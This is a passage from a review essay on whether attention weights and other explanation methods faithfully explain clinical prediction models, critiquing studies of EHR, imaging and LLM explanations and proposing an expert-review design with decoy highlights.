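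So instability alone doesn't prove that any of the thousand explanations is unfaithful, and Yadav and Subbian go somewhat too far if they mean that it does. But the reply doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. As the experiments with altered weights showed, attention can change a lot while the predictions stay almost the same, so two versions may use the same features and still display different weights. A removal test on each version can separate these cases. Suppose it gives the following results for one patient:

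| | Attention on creatinine | Attention on urea | Fall in risk without creatinine | Fall in risk without urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Version 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Version 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Versions 1 and 2 have different attention weights because they rely on different features, and the weights describe each version correctly. Version 3 relies on creatinine, as Version 1 does, but its weights highlight urea, as Version 2's do. Researchers who compare only the weights can't tell Version 2 from Version 3.

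This instability means that one model's highlights can't be read as facts about the disease. The patients and their illness are the same in all thousand runs, and only the random starting values differ. If researchers train one model, find high attention on sodium at hour 12, and report that early sodium is an important predictor of death, their finding may partly reflect the random seed. Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help, because it describes only the model they happened to train.

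A researcher who wants to learn about the disease should train many versions of the model and report how often each feature ranks near the top. Suppose lactate is in the top five in 95 of 100 runs, creatinine in 52, urea in 48, and at least one of these two kidney measures in 99. Then kidney function and lactate are both dependable predictors in these data, and the choice between creatinine and urea is close to arbitrary. This is a finding about prediction, not causes. A clinician looking at one patient needs to know what the installed model used, and can't learn that from an average over a hundred other models.

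### Better accuracy with attention

Developers sometimes support their explanations by showing that the model predicts worse without its attention layer. This shows that the layer helps prediction, but it can't show that the attention weights are good explanations, because the model without attention has no weights to compare them with.

The log-odds experiment by Jain and colleagues supports the same point, since fixed weights raised their LSTM's AUROC nearly as much as learned attention did. If two quite different sets of weights produce most of the same gain, we can't use the gain to decide which set to display.

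Attention can improve accuracy without ranking the important words correctly. Much of a long clinical note is boilerplate, and a model that can give boilerplate almost no weight will predict better than one that can't. Accuracy would be nearly the same even if the model ranked the remaining words almost at random, but the highlights on a screen show that ranking.

*Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* tried four attention designs on a diabetes classification task in Korea. All four predicted very well, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer one design's highlights over another's.

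Removing the attention layer would be more informative if researchers explained both versions of the model with the same outside method, such as SHAP. They could then see whether adding attention changed which features the model relies on, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

### XGBoost and an LSTM on the same records

In *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) compared an attention LSTM with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They generated artificial patient histories so they would know which events affected the outcome. Of the 45 event codes, 30 affected it and 15 were noise. For example, a patient with two "adverse" events and one "helper" event had a 90% chance of a bad outcome, and a patient with two protective events had a 10% chance.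 The order of events was irrelevant in one dataset, and recent events had more effect in the other.

The two models predicted about equally well when order was irrelevant, with AUROCs of 0.818 for XGBoost and 0.828 for the LSTM. When order mattered, the LSTM was ahead, 0.876 against 0.832. Cheong and colleagues then measured the overlap between each explanation's top features and the true drivers, and averaged it over patients. They used SHAP, two forms of attention, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score backwards through the network to the inputs:

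| Explanation | Order irrelevant | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, LRP | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Dot-product attention, the simplest form, mostly highlighted the wrong events. SHAP and LRP found the drivers almost every time on the first dataset, so the LSTM had evidently learned to use them, and the noise codes carried no information that could have helped it. Self-attention, in which every event also attends to every other, did much better, so the result shouldn't be generalized to all forms of attention.

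Cheong and colleagues also conclude that the LSTM with SHAP or LRP gives better explanations than XGBoost. The table only weakly supports this because the two models were tested differently. For XGBoost, the comparison covered all 45 codes, including those absent from the patient's history, and 30 of them were correct answers. Thirty codes chosen at random would score 0.67, so XGBoost's 0.72 is only a little better than chance. For the LSTM, only the events in the patient's history counted, and at most three were drivers. In a history of 15 different events with three drivers, a random choice would score 0.20. Dot-product attention appears to do no better than this baseline.

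They repeated the comparison on Medicare claims, this time to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. The AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.918 for XGBoost and 0.923 for the LSTM, but the explanations differed. Known risk factors made up 12 of the LSTM's 30 most important codes overall but only 2 of XGBoost's top 24. For individual patients, the average overlap with known risk factors was 0.31 for the LSTM with SHAP, 0.26 with LRP and 0.02 with dot-product attention. XGBoost's higher score of 0.45 is about what chance would give if the scoring worked as it did on the artificial data, because almost half of the roughly 1,000 codes were known risk factors.

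These scores measure how well each model's list matches an outside reference. They don't directly compare XGBoost's list with the LSTM's, and two lists could have the same score without sharing any features.

Cheong and colleagues also found that training choices changed the explanations more than the predictions. An LSTM that was slightly too large and had a faster learning rate predicted about as well as the right-sized one but gave very different explanations. XGBoost's overlap with the true drivers peaked at 0.764 after 11 rounds of training and had fallen to 0.723 by round 19, when its AUROC was highest. They recommend using the smallest model that predicts well, which seems sensible, and checking its explanations against known drivers during training. That check is risky on real records, because a developer who keeps training until the highlights match textbook knowledge is selecting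 for plausibility and may discard a model that reflects something new.

### SHAP and Taylor decomposition in two Australian hospitals

In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) predicted whether an adult on a hospital ward would set off a "red flag" alert for deterioration in the next eight hours, and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network five times each. They explained XGBoost with SHAP, and the network with SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction back through the network's layers and gives only positive scores. The models did not use attention, but the comparison is useful because it varies the model and the explanation method separately.

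These were the top five features for ward patients as a group after the first run:

| Rank | XGBoost, SHAP | Network, SHAP | Network, Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Oxygen saturation | Number of vital signs recorded |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Length of stay | Length of stay |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Systolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of vital signs recorded | Systolic blood pressure |
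| 5 | Minimum oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate | Oxygen flow rate |

The explanations look quite consistent in which features make the top five. Both methods gave the same five for the network (top-five agreement of 1), although the rank correlation within those five is only 0.3. SHAP's lists for the two models share four of five features, and the feature unique to each list concerns oxygen.

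The methods agreed much less on individual patients. All of them named the same top two features, in any order, for only 20% of ward patients, and the same top three for less than 3%. On the readmission task, they agreed on the top feature for 55% of patients and on the top two for less than 1%. Averaging over patients can thus produce similar lists even when the explanations shown at the bedside rarely match.

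Brankovic and colleagues report much better agreement on the single top feature for ward patients, 84%. This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. Among correctly predicted alerts, SHAP ranked an administrative feature such as length of stay first in 37% of XGBoost's cases, while Taylor decomposition did so in 2.7% of the network's. If both percentages came from the same patients, the two methods could agree on the top feature at most about two-thirds of the time. The figures may cover different patients, but the 84% is still weak evidence of agreement.

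After the models were retrained, SHAP's group-level rankings stayed largely consistent, while those from Taylor decomposition were the least consistent. Rankings also changed with the network design. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues) applied Taylor decomposition to a convolutional network (one that combines neighbouring inputs) trained on ward data from the same hospital and period. Level of consciousness came first in that network's list but isn't in the top five for the simpler network above. The two lists share three features.

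In the 2023 benchmark, Brankovic and colleagues also compared the explanations with the hospital's records of which vital sign had triggered each patient's alert. For correct predictions, the top-ranked feature was that vital sign in 48% of cases for XGBoost with SHAP, 69% for the network with SHAP and 73% for the network with Taylor decomposition. After excluding patients whose top feature was administrative, the researchers found matches in 75% to 80% of cases for all three.

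The study calls the recorded trigger the "ground truth", but the trigger shows what set off the alert, which may differ from what the model used to predict it. If XGBoost relied on length of stay for a patient whose oxygen later fell, highlighting "length of stay" would be faithful to the model but count as a miss. A model may also predict falling oxygen from a rising breathing rate. The benchmark does measure whether the highlight shows what is about to go wrong, which a nurse would want to know. That measure needs a simple comparison, such as how often "oxygen saturation" would match if the screen showed it for every patient, but the study doesn't give one.

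In the 2023 version, the researchers wrote that the 75–80% matches made the explanations "potentially reliable and actionable". But in the published version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), they found that matches ranging from 0.47 to 0.8, together with inconsistent explanations, undermined reliability. They concluded that clinicians should not use the explanations to guide treatment, though developers may find them useful for troubleshooting. The later conclusion is the better one because agreement was low for individual patients.

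### Agreement without faithfulness

Agreement between explanations, like disagreement, doesn't settle whether they are right. A program that highlights lactate for every patient, whatever the model, would be perfectly stable, but its highlights would have no connection to any prediction. In a less extreme case, two explanation methods may make the same mistake because they fill in missing values in the same unrealistic way.

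Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, looked for this problem in six language models answering 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Google's medically tuned MedGemma, answered between 55% and 87% of the questions correctly. None was a frontier model. Each model answered every question ten times, which measured its consistency, and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. Bolla and colleagues removed these concepts from the question one at a time and counted a concept as a cause if removing it changed the answer.

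Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. Scores tended to be lower when a model answered a question more consistently. The rank correlation was −0.47 across the 900 combinations of model and question, and it was negative for all six models. Correct answers also had lower scores than incorrect ones (0.21 against 0.40). MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer in 91% of repeated runs, but only 13% of its cited concepts passed. DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable explanations of the six models and the highest score, 0.33.

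Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.088. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, but the Jaccard index for their concepts was only 0.093. Bolla and colleagues conclude that two models with the same answer don't necessarily corroborate each other.

The warning is sound, but the problem is probably smaller than the numbers suggest. If a model answers the same question inconsistently, its answer may change after any edit, or after none. If it gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two independent runs differ 42% of the time, so 42% of irrelevant concepts could count as causes. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero on those concepts. This difference alone would produce a negative correlation between consistency and the faithfulness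 score. Easy questions may strengthen the correlation, because they often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them doesn't change the answer.

The low overlap between models has a similar weakness. When a model answered the same question twice, its two lists of concepts had an average Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.14, although its written reasoning stayed fairly similar. The index between different models, 0.088, is in the same range, so varied wording or an arbitrary choice among many relevant concepts may explain much of the low overlap.

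Two extra measurements would fix most of this: how often the answer changes after rerunning the unedited question, and how often it changes after removing a random uncited concept. If removing cited concepts changes a consistent model's answer no more often than these controls do, its consistency isn't evidence for its explanations.

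## What can clinicians tell us about highlighted features?

A model that predicts death from hospital notes might give its largest weight to the phrase "comfort measures only", which staff write when they have stopped trying to prolong a patient's life. Removing the phrase would sharply lower the predicted risk, so the highlight would pass a removal test. But a clinician would see at once that the phrase reflects a decision staff had already made, and that the prediction would not help anyone still choosing a treatment. Developers call this a data leak, because the model uses information that nobody would have when the prediction was needed.

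The best reason to show highlights to clinicians is probably to catch mistakes like this. In most published reviews, clinicians instead judge whether the highlights look reasonable, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### A text search that did as well as attention

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built CAML, a network that predicts from an intensive-care discharge summary which of nearly 9,000 billing codes apply. It computes a separate set of attention weights for each code. To test whether these weights explain the predictions, they drew 100 predicted codes at random and, for each code, showed a physician one snippet from each of four methods. Each snippet had four highlighted words with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method had produced which snippet,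 and marked every snippet that adequately explained the code.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Match with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The snippets in the second row came from a text search that finds the four-word phrase most similar to the code's official description, without using CAML. The physician found them informative about as often as CAML's snippets. This is not very surprising, since he could see the description while judging them.

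Mullenbach and colleagues point out that the text search had an "unfair" advantage because they left out cases where no phrase in the note resembled the description, about 12% of the total. Counting those cases as failures would lower the text search's result from 48 to about 42. With one physician and 100 codes, neither 42 nor 48 is clearly different from 46.

Logistic regression predicted much worse than CAML (F1 score of 0.27 against 0.54), but its snippets were nearly as convincing. For one patient's systolic heart failure code, the physician marked the logistic regression passage, which contained "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative. He did not mark the passage picked out by CAML's attention, which was about a leaking mitral valve, as informative.

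The physician's approval of a passage doesn't show that CAML used it, because the physician also approved passages found by a text search. The review does suggest that attention often leads to a relevant passage, which helps someone checking a code, although attention did this for fewer than half of the codes.

### Which explanations do clinicians prefer?

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, of whom 78% were nurses and three were doctors. The clinicians saw explanations for a model that predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. Each clinician saw four kinds of explanation, with one example of each: raw attention, LIME, three similar past patients, and reasons written by GPT-4.

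Fifteen preferred the written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and no one ranked attention first. Twenty-one said the attention highlights had little relevance to the outcome, and several were bothered by highlights on words like "of" and "with".

Some of this may be due to the display, which always highlighted the 30% of words with the most attention. It is hard to believe that 30% of an admission note matters. The model was also weak, with 87.9% accuracy on a test set where predicting survival for everyone would have been 89.6% accurate, so there may have been little for any explanation to reveal.

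Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to make sure none contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This probably made all the methods look better than they would in a hospital, and it removed the errors that clinicians are best placed to catch. Clinicians still rated attention the least reasonable method and the hardest to understand, so the survey is fairly good evidence that they dislike raw attention highlights on notes.

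Clinicians' confidence is poor evidence about which explanation to trust. Eighteen of the 32 clinicians agreed that GPT-4's reasons increased their confidence, but GPT-4 wrote those reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, with no information about how the prediction model had worked. It could give good medical arguments for and against the prediction, but it could not identify which of them had influenced the model.

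### Finding the lesion on a scan

With medical images, an expert can answer the more precise question of whether the highlight is on the lesion. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, built a transformer that analyses each slice of a scan and then uses attention to combine the slices. They compared its attention maps with maps for a ResNet, an older type of image network. They made the ResNet maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient method for such networks. A radiologist with five years of experience rated 50 randomly chosen maps per model from each of three datasets, without knowing which model each map came from.

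| Scans (50 maps per model) | Right slice: attention | Right slice: Grad-CAM | Centre of lesion: attention | Centre of lesion: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 | 23 | 26 | 0 |
| Chest CT | 49 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| Knee MRI | 47 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All 150 | 136 | 37 | 57 | 0 |

Because the maps were chosen at random, these counts estimate how often each kind of map locates the lesion. The counts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. On knee scans, attention looks excellent if the radiologist only has to find the torn cartilage in the highlighted slice, but nearly useless if the map has to mark the tear itself.

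Both the model and the explanation method differ, so either could account for the gap. On knees, the ResNet had an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the transformer, and may have been poor at locating the tear. The blinding was probably imperfect, because Grad-CAM's maps were often spread over many slices and the radiologist could have learned to recognise them after a few examples. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that using several radiologists would have made the result more robust.

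They also treat the better maps as evidence of how the model reaches its decisions. Supporting that claim would require another experiment, such as hiding the lesion and checking whether the model's diagnosis changes.

### Two reviews of the same heatmaps

The choice of cases and reviewers can matter as much as the choice of question. Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) ran two quite different reviews in *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can progress through dysplasia (abnormal, precancerous tissue) to cancer. Their models divide a biopsy slide into small tiles and use attention to combine them, which gives a heatmap of the slide.

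For the first review, they picked one slide from each of four diagnostic classes, choosing slides that all five of their best models had classified correctly. The reviewer was a pathologist who had helped make the original diagnoses and so already knew where the evidence was. The pathologist found that the heatmaps covered some but not all of the relevant tissue. The five models combined recognised only 52% of dysplastic slides, so a dysplastic slide that all five classified correctly was likely an easy one.

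The second review was much better designed. Kazemi and colleagues chose 35 heatmaps at random from dysplastic and cancerous slides, whether or not the model's prediction was right. Three pathologists, two of them still in training, scored the heatmaps independently without seeing the model's name or prediction. The average score for alignment with the relevant tissue was 3.47 out of 5. The reviewers also reported faults, including too little attention to dysplastic tissue and too much to dead or inflamed tissue.

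Some heatmaps highlighted the right tissue even though the model's diagnosis was wrong, so they would have misled a pathologist who took a sensible heatmap as a sign of a correct diagnosis.

The pathologists' agreement was 0.65 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.37 to 0.81. This figure describes the reliability of the average of all three scores. The reliability of one pathologist's scores follows from the standard formula, with $R$ for the reliability of the average and $k$ for the number of raters:

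$$\frac{R}{k-(k-1)R} = \frac{0.651}{3 - 2 \times 0.651} \approx 0.38$$

So a single reviewer would have been a rather unreliable judge of these heatmaps. The CAML and slice-transformer studies each had only one.

It is also hard to say whether 3.47 is a good score. The pathologists didn't rate any fake heatmaps, so we don't know what score a map that simply highlighted the densest tissue would have received.

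### When clinicians agree on average but not on patients

Yeo and colleagues had four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compare explanations for 50 intensive-care patients. The specialists read short paragraphs rather than heatmaps. For each patient, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote one paragraph from the 75 measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest and another from five clinical concepts from Yeo and colleagues' own method, with labels such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury). For both paragraphs, the language model also received the patient's full table of measurements. The panel did not compare attention with anything, but its results show how easily such a review can go wrong.

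By majority vote, the specialists thought the concept-based paragraph was better at identifying clinical concepts for 39 patients and worse for 4, with 7 ties. They found it more useful for deciding what to do next for 23 patients and less useful for 9.

Much of this advantage seems to come from the labels. The concept-based paragraphs won 33 comparisons to 15 with the labels, but only 24 to 23 when Yeo and colleagues removed them. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged both sets of comparisons, so we don't know how the specialists would have voted. In a further test, Claude first grouped the measurements from integrated gradients into its own concepts, and the resulting paragraphs beat the concept-based ones 39 to 11. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

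The specialists also disagreed about individual patients. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.04 for identifying concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for how well the paragraph matched the analysis behind it.

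Yeo and colleagues attribute these low values partly to the specialists' different habits with ties. On the last question, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. Yeo and colleagues also report that when two specialists both picked a winner on the concept question, they agreed 68% of the time. But all four generally preferred the concept-based paragraphs, and they would still have agreed about 64% of the time if each had kept the same overall preferences and applied them to patients at random. The panel's result is therefore stronger evidence of a general preference for one style of writing than of which patients received a better explanation.

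The same specialists were more helpful when they checked the labels. They rated 30 labels between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, though six labels got a low score from at least one specialist. A common complaint was that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when its variables could not distinguish between types of shock, a clinical error that a removal test would never detect.

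### Marking the evidence in advance

Experts can also mark the important evidence before they see any highlights, so that the highlights don't influence their judgement. Researchers can use the same marks to test many methods. For *MDACE* (2023), Cheng and colleagues had professional medical coders mark the passages in MIMIC-III records that justify each billing code. The dataset has 3,934 marked passages in 302 inpatient records and 5,563 in 52 records coded for doctors' fees.

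Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used these marks to measure plausibility and tested faithfulness separately. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies attention by a score computed from gradients. Combined with training that made the model more robust to small changes in its input, it produced explanations about as good as those of a model trained on the coders' marks, or better. Training without the marks avoids an expense and leaves them available for testing. If a model has been trained to highlight what coders highlight, its agreement with coders mainly shows that the training worked.

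Expert marks are incomplete. If a note mentions heart failure in six places and the coder marks one, a highlight on any of the other five counts as an error. A model may also use good evidence that no coder would think to mark.

Yeo and colleagues used SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, instead of expert marks to label each measurement as a sign of severe illness or not. They then checked whether explanations ranked the severe measurements higher. For their pretrained transformer, integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.549 on this test, and WinIT, a method that removes features over windows of time, had 0.611. Integrated gradients did better in the removal test, however, so WinIT's explanations were more plausible but less faithful to the model.

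Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, also separated plausibility from causal effect. They studied language models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They measured plausibility as the share of attention that fell inside boxes radiologists had drawn around the finding. To measure causal effect, they covered the image with grey one patch at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. They then correlated the attention map with the map of these shifts.

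| Model | Attention inside the box | Causal effect inside the box | Correlation of attention with causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 8.7% | 14.8% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 3.1% | −0.12 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 6.6% | 0.5% | +0.14 |

Covering the patches suggests that little of Qwen3-VL's answer depended on the boxed area, although a radiologist who saw only the attention maps would probably think its attention was the best focused on the right area. The same radiologist would have underrated MedGemma, which relied on the boxed area more than its attention map implied. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any causal effect for attention to correlate with. Qwen3-VL's figures come from a coarser grid than the others and are not strictly comparable.

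Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that these heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful". The causal test supports this, although MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive on a second dataset, at about 0.06. It seems safer to say that attention was nearly unrelated to causal effect than that the two were negatively correlated.

Their evidence on expert overlap is less clear. On a dataset with precise outlines of each finding, they stress that no language model placed more than 22% of its highlighting inside the outline. But one of the X-ray classifiers used as a positive control placed only 20.9% there. They report the correlation with causal effect only for the language models, so we can't tell whether a good heatmap would have scored well on that measure. All the language models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the much larger ones now in use.

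### Do sensible highlights mean a reliable prediction?

Many clinicians would trust a prediction more if the highlights matched their own reasoning. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, tested whether they should. Their transformer used an MRI scan and 18 clinical variables to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes, and they used gradient-weighted attention to explain its predictions. A radiologist, a surgeon and a radiation oncologist, who did not know the true outcomes, agreed on a score for each of 160 scans for whether attention was concentrated on the lymph node area. The three clinicians also ranked the 18 variables by relevance, and Kobayashi and colleagues compared this ranking with each patient's attention ranking.

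For the 100 test patients, the experts rated the agreement between the scan highlights and their own reasoning as high in 18% of cases, intermediate in 44% and low in 38%. Agreement had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was correct (0.03 for the scans and −0.03 for the clinical variables).

A simpler signal, the variation in the model's own predictions, worked better. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the model 100 times on slightly shifted or flipped versions of each scan and computed an uncertainty score from how much the prediction varied. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with correctness, so uncertain predictions were more often wrong. Adding the experts' agreement scores changed the correlation to −0.28. Among the 20 patients whose predictions varied least, the model's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.68 for all 100 patients.

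The study has limits. Its model was right for 60% of the test patients, only slightly better than the 57% it would have achieved by predicting "no spread" for everyone. With 100 patients, the measured correlation of 0.03 is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2. The physicians never used the highlights to make a decision, so the result concerns the model's uncertainty rather than theirs. Still, anyone who wants clinicians to treat sensible highlights as a sign of a reliable prediction should first show that predictions with sensible highlights are more reliable.

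### Do highlights improve decisions?

In a fair test of whether highlights improve decisions, both groups of clinicians see the model's prediction, but only one group sees the highlights. Otherwise, the measured effect of the highlights includes any benefit of the prediction itself.

Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were. Half saw only a model's predictions, and half also saw heatmaps on the X-rays. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

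| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline accuracy of 73.0% with no AI. Most of the gain from the standard model came from its predictions, and the extra 1.5 points with heatmaps could easily be chance. With the biased models, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point recovery would not make up for the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

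The study used written cases and heatmaps that did not come from attention. Its result is still relevant here because explanations are supposed to help most when a model is wrong, and few studies have tested that directly.

In *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had nineteen intensive-care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses in a simulated unit. The physicians made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI suggestion with four types of explanation. They looked at unsafe suggestions significantly more than at safe ones, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look significantly more at any of the explanations when the suggestion was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

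With only 19 physicians, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and physicians may look at an explanation without using it. But an earlier experiment by the same group, with 86 intensive-care doctors and written cases, had a similar result. AI suggestions changed the doses that doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not change them further. What the doctors said about the usefulness of explanations again did not match their behaviour. This mismatch is a problem for surveys such as Hou and Wang's, which depend entirely on what clinicians say.

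### Should hospitals ask for explanations at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations cannot reassure a clinician about an individual prediction. Suppose a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the lower part of one lung. That area may contain cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart and traces of how the image was taken, and the heatmap doesn't show which of these the model used. The clinician has to guess, and will tend to choose the one that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help developers find faults, but they want hospitals to rely on thorough validation of the model.

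Replying in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept many concerns about current methods but argue that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. They also argue that explanations remain central to how clinicians work with machines.

Validation estimates how well a model performs on average for patients like those in the study. A faithful explanation might help a doctor notice problems that validation can't catch, such as a mistyped potassium result for today's patient or a change in the hospital's laboratory equipment last week. A model with a data leak could even pass validation if the validation records contained the same leak.

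But this argument supports explanations that work, and experiments have given little evidence that highlights work at the bedside. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians the kind of case where an explanation should have exposed a faulty model, and heatmaps made at most a small difference. On the evidence so far, Ghassemi and colleagues are right about individual patients. Cinà and colleagues have the stronger argument when a team has time to examine many explanations, as the specialists did when they found the misleading shock label.

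### How to design an expert review

A good review needs decoys, which are highlights that do not come from the model's explanation. CAML's text search was one in effect, although Mullenbach and colleagues presented it as a competing method. A review could go like this:

1. Choose cases at random from the patients the model is meant for. Add extra wrong predictions if there would otherwise be too few to analyse.
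2. Prepare several versions of each case: the real highlights, random ones, highlights from another patient with the same prediction, and a fixed list of textbook risk factors.
3. Give every version the same number of highlights and the same colours, so that reviewers can't recognise the source.
4. Recruit at least three clinicians who did not build the model or make the original diagnoses. Have them score the cases independently, without knowing the source of the highlights or whether the prediction was right.
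5. Ask separately whether the highlights are relevant, whether anything important is missing, and whether any of them suggests a data leak or a clinical error.
6. Report the agreement between reviewers for each question, and report the scores for right and wrong predictions separately.

Suppose the average relevance scores, out of 5, are these:

| Highlights | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
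|---|---|---|
| From the model | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Textbook list | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| From another patient | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Random | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Without the decoys, a developer could report that clinicians rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5. The decoys show that clinicians would rate a list of risk factors just as highly, even if it ignored both the patient and the model. The second column shows that the highlights look equally good when the model is wrong, so clinicians can't use them to spot bad predictions.

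Better scores than these would still only show that the highlights are plausible, so the developer should also run a removal test on the same cases. If the highlights pass both tests, the next step is a randomised study with three groups of clinicians, who see the prediction alone, the prediction with real highlights, or the prediction with decoys. The decoy group is needed because any highlight might make clinicians slow down and look at the record again. If decoys improve decisions as much as real highlights, the benefit comes from that second look.

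## What can an explanation of one patient show?

Choi and colleagues used one patient from their test set as evidence that RETAIN was interpretable. A single-patient example like this is a figure or passage that presents the explanation for one chosen patient as evidence that the model is interpretable. It takes much less work than a removal test or an expert review, and many papers include no other evidence of interpretability.

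### How common is the practice?

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing, though this share fell over the period. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%, and some had both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field. Some authors ran no tests because they considered their model interpretable by design, a common argument for attention.

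Newer reviews count slightly different things. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer yes/no questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included user studies. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The other 44% of papers may have tested something other than faithfulness, so they didn't necessarily rely on anecdotes. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers included a human evaluation, but it searched for these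 by keyword, so it probably missed some.

Evaluation of explanations is no better in medical studies. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 studies from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 27 (44.3%) evaluated their explanations only qualitatively, and none of the 61 tested faithfulness. The 44.3% is only a rough guide to how often attention on patient records is judged from one patient, because a qualitative evaluation might include a dozen heatmaps and most of these studies used Grad-CAM on images. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of studies up to the end of 2024, about half the studies (193) validated their explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied mainly on expert opinion and 10 on quantitative measures, most of which assessed the predictions instead of the explanations.

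### Three published patients

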